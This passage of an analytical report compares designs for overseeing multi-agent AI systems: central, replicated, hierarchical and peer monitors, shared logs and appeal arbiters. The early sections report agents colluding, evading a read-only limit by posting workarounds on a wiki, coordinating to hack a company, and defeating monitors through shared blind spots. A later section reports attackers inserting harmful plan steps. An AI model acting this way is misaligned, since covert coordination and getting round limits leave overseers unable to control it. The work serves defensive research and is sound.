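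The example leaves out what a system could gain by reporting the other. If the owner keeps an honest system running and the system values this at more than 0.5, it does better by reporting. But it would have to trust the owner to do this, and the owner would have to check that the report is true. Critics also expect highly capable systems to predict one another's choices much better than people can, which might let them coordinate without exchanging messages.

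Copies of the same model pose another problem, because each may expect the others to reason as it does. A firm can treat all copies as a single source of evidence and use different models for the most important checks. This only partly solves the problem, because many language models have learned from much the same text and may share more knowledge than their designers intended.

Recent incidents show that limits on communication can also fail. Clark describes OpenAI agents that were allowed to read web pages but not to write on them. They found a way to post on an obscure German wiki, where they shared answers and ways around their restrictions. Researchers found about 18,000 of their posts. In *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, the research strategist Will Anderson describes a group of OpenAI agents that secretly coordinated to hack a company. He warns that misaligned behaviour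 may be correlated across copies of a model.

The DeepMind experiment is some evidence that collusion is not inevitable. It combined several conditions that favour collusion, including identical models, free communication and visible actions, yet 24 agents refused to take part. Their refusal had little effect because the cheats didn't need them. The result is also weak evidence about systems much more capable than Gemini 3.1 Pro, which are the critics' main concern.

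Measures against collusion can also make checking harder. The whistleblowers discovered the false proofs because everyone could read the library, and agents that share a budget need to know what the others have spent. A firm can reduce this conflict by using ordinary software to give each checker the relevant orders, bills and balances. The checker would have no way to talk to the other checkers or to the agent it is checking. The finance agent could then reject the parts order but could not trade its approval for a favour. The checkers would still depend on the software to show them the right records.

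## Central and distributed oversight compared

Agents that check one another usually each see only part of the situation, while an omniscient monitor would see all of it. Computer scientists have studied how much this difference matters in planning problems, where a group of agents tries to earn the highest possible joint score.

### What a full view is worth in theory

*The Complexity of Decentralized Control of Markov Decision Processes* (Bernstein, Zilberstein and Immerman, 2013; first presented in 2000) compares planning problems that differ in what the agents can observe. In each problem, the world has a finite number of states, and each action changes the state, partly by chance, and earns or loses points. A planner decides in advance how the agents should act over a fixed number of steps.

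| Who carries out the plan | Difficulty of finding the best plan | What this means |
|---|---|---|
| One controller that sees the full state | P-complete | The time needed grows only polynomially with the number of states |
| One controller with a partial view | PSPACE-complete | Probably no polynomial-time method exists, and known exact methods can take exponential time |
| Two or more agents with separate partial views | NEXP-complete | No polynomial-time method exists, and the worst cases probably take doubly exponential time |

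A controller with a full view can plan backwards from the last step, choosing the best action for each state at each step. With 1,000 states and 10 steps, it makes 10,000 choices. An agent with a partial view has to act on everything it has observed so far. After ten yes-or-no observations, it could have any of 1,024 histories, and its plan needs an action for each. The planner can't choose these actions for one agent at a time, because each agent's best action depends on what the others will do in each of their possible histories.

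The proof uses a game in which two agents each see one square of a grid and choose a tile for it. A smaller version shows how separate views lower the best achievable score. Suppose a firm has three machines. The buying agent must order a part for one machine chosen at random, and the scheduling agent must book a technician for a machine also chosen at random. Each agent picks morning or afternoon. Jobs on the same machine must fall in the same half of the day, and jobs on different machines must fall in different halves because the firm can switch off only one machine at a time.

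A monitor that sees both jobs can succeed every time. If neither agent knows the other's machine, the best they can do is agree on a rule beforehand, such as running jobs on machines 1 and 2 in the morning and jobs on machine 3 in the afternoon.

| | Technician for machine 1 (morning) | Technician for machine 2 (morning) | Technician for machine 3 (afternoon) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Part for machine 1 (morning) | Success | Failure | Success |
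| Part for machine 2 (morning) | Failure | Success | Success |
| Part for machine 3 (afternoon) | Success | Success | Success |

The agents succeed in seven of the nine equally likely cases, or 78%. No rule can be perfect, because it would have to assign three machines to three different halves of the day, and there are only two. Each agent has eight possible rules, and none of the 64 pairs succeeds in more than seven cases.

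In the full game, 40 coin flips are enough to choose two squares on a grid of more than a million. A problem with a short description can therefore require a plan with more than a million tiles, which is why planning takes so long.

However, the agents in the small game can succeed every time without a monitor if the buying agent tells the scheduling agent which machine it has. If each success is worth 9 units, the message raises their average payoff from 7 to 9, so it is worth sending if sending it takes less than 2 units off that payoff. *The Communicative Multiagent Team Decision Problem* (Pynadath and Tambe, 2011) analyses this kind of trade-off and how the difficulty of planning depends on what agents observe and how much messages reduce the team's payoff.

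The theorem also gives only limited support for a central monitor, because it concerns the best possible plan in the worst case. *Decentralized Control of Cooperative Systems* (2011) shows that some problems are easier. Planning is only NP-complete if the agents don't affect one another's situations or observations and their observations together reveal the full state. Even a central monitor with a full view may have too many joint states to plan for, since their number grows exponentially with the number of agents. A real central monitor has a partial view, which puts it in the PSPACE-complete case.

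Control theorists have studied a compromise between one overall supervisor and none. Liu, Komenda and Li (2021), in *Supervisory Control of Multi-Agent Discrete-Event Systems with Partial Observation*, consider supervisors that block actions to keep a system within a specification. Engineers have to recompute or reconfigure a single supervisor when agents join or leave. If the agents fall into groups with the same structure, a template for each group can give a supervisor whose size doesn't depend on the number of agents. For larger templates, the paper proposes local supervisors with a coordinator. Together these never allow an action a single supervisor for the same model would forbid, but they may forbid some actions it would allow, as fixed quotas do in the budget case.

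### What central coordination gained and cost

Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, compared designs experimentally. They tested nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, the strongest of which were GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5, on six sets of tasks. One model was no longer available for two of the sets, which left 260 combinations of model, design and task set. They kept the tools, prompts and computing budget the same for all five designs:

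- a single agent;
- independent agents, whose answers the software joined together without comparing them;
- centralised agents, which worked for an orchestrator that checked and combined their results;
- decentralised agents, which debated and sought a consensus;
- a hybrid with both an orchestrator and messages between agents.

The table shows average success rates on five of the task sets.

| Tasks | Single agent | Centralised | Decentralised | Independent |
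|---|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 35% | 63% | 61% | 55% |
| Web research | 32% | 32% | 35% | 21% |
| Office work | 63% | 62% | 66% | 56% |
| Software repair | 52% | 51% | 49% | 44% |
| Planning in the game Minecraft | 57% | 28% | 33% | 17% |

On the sixth set, which consists of command-line tasks, central coordination lowered success from 34% to 28%, while independent agents scored 35%. Across all six sets, the centralised design averaged about 44% and the single agent 45.5%.

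Central coordination helped most when the work divided naturally into separate parts. In financial analysis, one agent could read the news, another the company's filings and a third its operations, before the orchestrator combined their findings. The Minecraft tasks had to be done in sequence, and a single agent looked up a recipe, moved the materials and made the object. The centralised system gave one agent the recipe and another the inventory, although neither job needed a separate agent, and used much of its budget on messages. Across the study, the centralised system averaged 27.7 turns, compared with 7.2 for a single agent and 26.1 for the decentralised design.

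The researchers also estimated how errors spread, using the text the agents produced to measure the extra work caused by coordination failures. With a single agent set at 1, the estimate was 17.2 for independent agents, 7.8 for decentralised ones and 4.4 for centralised ones. These figures do not count wrong answers. In the study's summary of success rates, independent agents failed on 63.0% of tasks, only 1.18 times the single-agent rate of 53.4%. Centralised agents failed on 53.7% and decentralised ones on 52.3%, so the apparent advantage of central checking did not lead to more completed tasks.

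The evidence on contradictions is more relevant to a consistency monitor. Agents contradicted themselves or their own premises at a rate of 16.8% in the independent design, 11.5% in the decentralised one and 9.1% in the centralised one. They failed to use information established earlier at rates of 24.1%, 11.2% and 8.3% respectively. Central checking had the lowest rates of both errors, but debate in the decentralised design achieved most of the reduction.

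Kim, Gu and colleagues found that adding agents tended to reduce performance where a single agent already succeeded on more than about 45% of tasks. This was their most statistically robust finding, but the gain from decentralised agents on office work is an exception to it. As single agents improve, they will pass that level on more existing tasks, but firms will also give agents harder tasks.

The study tested teams of up to nine agents, and its formula predicts that the number of turns rises from about 69 with six agents to 157 with ten. The researchers conclude that beyond three or four agents, a fixed budget leaves each with too little capacity to reason. *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) found a different optimum in software development, where token use per agent was lowest in teams of about eight. Total use still rose with each added agent, so eight was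 not necessarily the best size for the firm.

These results all concern how agents divide work, so they are better evidence of the drawbacks of routing work through a central party than of the value of a monitor that reads every agent's state and intervenes only in conflicts.

### Seeing a problem and stopping it

A monitor's warning helps only if something acts on it. *Why LLM Agents Collapse Without Oversight* (Wang, 2026) tested this with agents that review their own plans. In each run, an attacker inserted a harmful step into the plan and put it back after every revision. The same model then reviewed the plan for safety. In one condition, the software recorded the reviewer's warnings but continued the run, while in the other, any warning stopped it.

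| Tests | Attacks that succeeded when warnings were only recorded | Attacks that succeeded when warnings stopped the run |
|---|---|---|
| Main set, with commercial and open models | 48.3% | 10.8% |
| Larger set of 200 tasks | 58.0% | 5.3% |
| AgentDojo, an independent benchmark | 56.2% | 15.4% |

With enforcement, between 0% and 2% of attacks succeeded against each of the five commercial models in the first set of tasks. The software stopped at most 2% of harmless tasks. Enforcement worked less well when the software couldn't interpret the reviewer's verdict. With Grok-4 on AgentDojo, 47.3% of attacks still succeeded.

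The comparison separates detection from enforcement well, because the reviewer stayed the same and only the effect of its warnings changed. The result agrees with Heng's finding that teams exceeded their command limit even though they could see the count. Wang's formula for the result is less convincing. It says the attack success rate is at least 1 − p_d × p_e, where p_d is the chance of detection and p_e is the chance that the software acts on a warning. With Wang's estimate of about 0.71 for p_d, the formula predicts that nearly all attacks succeed without enforcement and at least 29% succeed with full enforcement. The measured rates were only 48.3% and 10.8%.

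One reason is that the formula covers a single review, while the runs had up to three. If each review independently caught 71% of attacks, three would miss only 2.4%. Attacks can also fail for reasons other than a warning, such as an agent abandoning its task. The formula is therefore a poor predictor of how much enforcement will help, though the experiment shows that enforcement helps a lot.

The paper's title makes a much larger claim about societies of agents. It refers to simulations on *Emergence World* (2026), a platform where agents live together for long periods and can vote to create agents, delete them or redistribute credits. According to Wang, three unsupervised societies collapsed into crime, starvation or enforced conformity, and the missing piece in all three was software that acted on warnings.

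Wang's experiments did not include these societies, and Wang calls the comparison only an analogy in an appendix. The paper also explains unanimous voting inconsistently, attributing it to enforcement without enough diversity in a diagram and to a lack of enforcement in the appendix. Testing the claim would require running the same society several times both with and without binding warnings.

Wang also compared different reviewers, with enforcement switched on. Attacks succeeded 4.5% of the time when a model reviewed its own plans and 10.3% of the time when a model from another company reviewed them. Wang attributes the difference to blind spots that the companies' models share. But all the successful attacks under cross-company review were against GPT-5.5. For Claude Opus 4.7, the success rate fell from 14.8% under self-review to zero under cross-company review. Shared blind spots alone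 wouldn't explain why changing the reviewer helped one model and harmed another, but differences in the reviewers' ability might.

### Where one firm's oversight ends

Enforcement also depends on who controls the agents. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan et al., 2026), a framework published in August for the Australian government, distinguishes three settings. In the simplest, one organisation governs every agent. In a federated setting, several organisations deploy agents under agreed rules. In an open environment, agents meet on public infrastructure that no central authority governs.

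According to the framework, agents' interactions can cause failures that no single organisation's controls can reach. Suppose three firms' buying agents each respond to a shortage by ordering twice what they need. Each order fits its firm's budget and rules, but together they make the shortage worse. A monitor inside one firm would find nothing wrong. If it had all three sets of orders, it could detect the problem, but it could still change only its own firm's orders.

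In *Beyond Single-Agent Safety* (December 2025), Bisconti, Galisai and colleagues argued that control can no longer rely on centralised monitoring. They gave three main reasons. As agents exchange messages, the meaning of their terms may drift until an observer can no longer interpret them. People may intervene too late because their authority over the agents is indirect and delayed. And a supervising model may have the same biases as the agents it watches, in which case adding more supervisors of the same kind doesn't help.

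The proposed Institutional AI design uses varied sources of evidence, provides more than one way to observe each event, and gives different supervisors separate authority. Some agents make rules, others interpret them, and others carry out tasks. Agents also rate one another, and those with poor ratings lose influence.

The paper reports no experiments. Its objections show that a central monitor may fail, but some also apply to peers. Agents that run on the same model share its biases whether they are supervisors or peers. Peer ratings could also silence a correct minority. In the DeepMind experiment, most agents didn't notice the cheating, so they would have had little reason to give the whistleblowers more influence.

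The paper's own measurements also require information from across the group. One is the time an error takes to reach half the agents. In a group of 100, an agent that hears from five neighbours can't tell when the fiftieth agent has adopted the error. An observer has to collect that information, but it doesn't need the power to give orders.

The two positions are compatible. Reid and colleagues show why some problems need information from several organisations, and Bisconti and colleagues give reasons not to let one supervisor interpret that information and act on it alone. They differ more in emphasis than in substance: Reid and colleagues start from who is able to act, while Bisconti and colleagues start from how groups of models behave.

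*Institutional AI* (2026) provides some experimental evidence that enforcing rules through software works better than writing them into agents' prompts. It simulated a market that agents could collude to divide among themselves. It compared no governance, a ban written into the prompts, and rules that software enforced while the agents traded, keeping a log that nobody could alter afterwards. Agents colluded less under the enforced rules than under either alternative. The comparison does not establish whether peers would enforce rules better than a central monitor.

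### Four designs side by side

A firm can choose a single central monitor, replicated monitors that follow a quorum, peer oversight, or a hierarchical design. In the hierarchical design, each group of agents has a local monitor, and a coordinator handles conflicts between groups. The table shows whether each entry rests mainly on a proof, an experiment or an argument.

| | Central | Replicated | Hierarchical | Peer |
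|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detecting joint conflicts | Possible from one place, but slow for some conditions (proof) | As for central, and the copies may share blind spots (experiment) | Misses conflicts between groups if the coordinator lacks the facts (proof) | Neighbours can be enough if their shared subjects form no ring (proof) |
| Delay | Grows sharply near full capacity (proof) | Agreement adds messages and time (experiment) | Short within a group, longer between groups (argument) | Debate takes about as many turns as central coordination (experiment) |
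| Behaviour under failure | Work stops or continues unchecked (argument) | Tolerates f dishonest copies out of 3f + 1 (proof) | A failed local monitor affects one group; a failed coordinator affects conflicts between groups (argument) | Several agents can have the power to prevent harm (proof), but may not use it (argument) |
| Trust required | Complete trust in one party (argument) | Trust in more than two-thirds of the copies (proof) | Trust in the local monitor and the coordinator (argument) | Trust that enough agents won't collude (argument) |
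| Privacy | One party holds everything (argument) | Every copy holds everything (argument) | The coordinator may need only summaries (argument) | Agents can compute some answers without revealing their data (proof) |
| Clear responsibility | One party makes each ruling (argument) | Signed votes identify who approved it (argument) | Clear within a group, less clear between groups (argument) | Overlaps unless one agent can settle the matter (proof) |

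The proofs depend on assumptions that a firm may not meet. For example, the guarantee for replicated monitors fails if all the copies misread the same rule. The experiments measured different things on different systems, and none compared all four designs on the same conflicts. The table is therefore better for identifying what could go wrong with a design than for adding up scores.

How much each row matters depends on the task. A short program that tracks the balance detects the conflict over the shared budget at once, so a firm can choose mainly by reliability and cost. Somebody has to interpret an unclear instruction such as "no new suppliers", so clear responsibility matters more there. If competitors share the system, privacy may rule out a central monitor that would work well inside one firm.

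The hierarchical entries also depend on how much the local monitors report to the coordinator. Sending everything removes the design's advantages in speed and privacy, but if the monitors send too little, the coordinator can miss conflicts, as happened in the document reviews, where workers had read both conflicting figures but often failed to report them. The firm can require every local monitor to send certain facts, such as planned spending and delivery dates, instead of leaving the selection to a model.

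### A shared log with several judges

Mixed designs can keep the records in one place and split the decisions among several judges. Agents write their plans to a shared log before they act, and entries can be added but not changed. The judges then read the log without seeing one another's opinions. Ordinary software holds back the disputed action until enough judges have ruled.

In the budget case, a simple program would add up the three plans in the log and find the overspend, so no language model would need to look for it. The judges would use the firm's priorities to decide which plan to change. Two of the three judges might have to agree, and a person would decide if all three disagreed.

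All the judges read the same log, so they share its gaps. Suppose the log omits the facts needed to detect 5% of conflicts, each judge independently misses 20% of the rest, and any one judge can raise an alarm. A single judge then misses 24% of all conflicts, and three together miss 5.8%. Adding more judges can't bring the figure below 5%. If all three judges make identical mistakes, they still miss 24%.

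Letting any judge raise an alarm also produces more false alarms. If each judge independently objects to 1% of harmless plans, three judges together stop about 3%. The firm can let one judge pause a plan but require two to cancel it. A false alarm from one judge then causes only a delay, provided that the others respond quickly.

Adding channels between the judges does not always help. In the study by Kim, Gu and colleagues, the hybrid design combined an orchestrator with direct messages between agents. It averaged 44.3 turns and had a coordination failure rate of 12.4%, compared with 1.8% for the centralised design and 3.2% for the decentralised one. A shared log with a fixed voting rule needs fewer messages than a committee of judges that also debates.

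### An arbiter used only on appeal

A firm can instead let a fixed rule settle most conflicts and call on an arbiter only when an agent objects. The arbiter then handles fewer cases and reads less private information. If 1,000 conflicts occur in a week and agents appeal 2% of them, the arbiter decides 20.

Since no agent noticed the conflict in the original budget case, the firm also needs a program that detects overspending. The agents first reserve money, and the payment system releases it only after a short period for appeals:

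1. The buying agent reserves 40 units and the scheduling agent reserves 35, which leaves 25.
2. The finance agent asks for 30. The program refuses because only 25 remain, and tells the agent why.
3. The finance agent appeals and submits the insurance bill, which is due on Friday.
4. The arbiter reads the three requests, the bill and the firm's priorities, which put legal obligations first and allow shorter bookings for workers.
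5. It reduces the workers' reservation to 30 and approves the insurance, so the total is exactly 100.
6. The program checks the new total and releases the money.

The arbiter never needs the agents' full contexts. No money has left the account, so nobody has to cancel an order. If the arbiter misunderstands the priorities, it may choose the wrong plan to change, but the program still prevents spending above 100. If the arbiter is unavailable, the finance agent has to wait, so the firm needs someone who can decide before Friday.

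The design also depends on agents appealing the right rulings. An agent might accept a harmful ruling because it doesn't understand the consequences, or appeal every refusal to try to get more money. The firm can have a person or another model review a random sample of rulings that no one appealed, and limit repeated appeals that contain no new evidence.

If the dispute involves a supplier, the two firms could keep a joint log of orders, promises and deliveries, while each keeps its agents' contexts private. They would name the arbiter in their contract and specify which payments it can withhold. In an open environment without such a contract, the buying firm can limit its own agent's spending, keep signed records and refuse further trade, but it can't force an unknown agent to accept a ruling.
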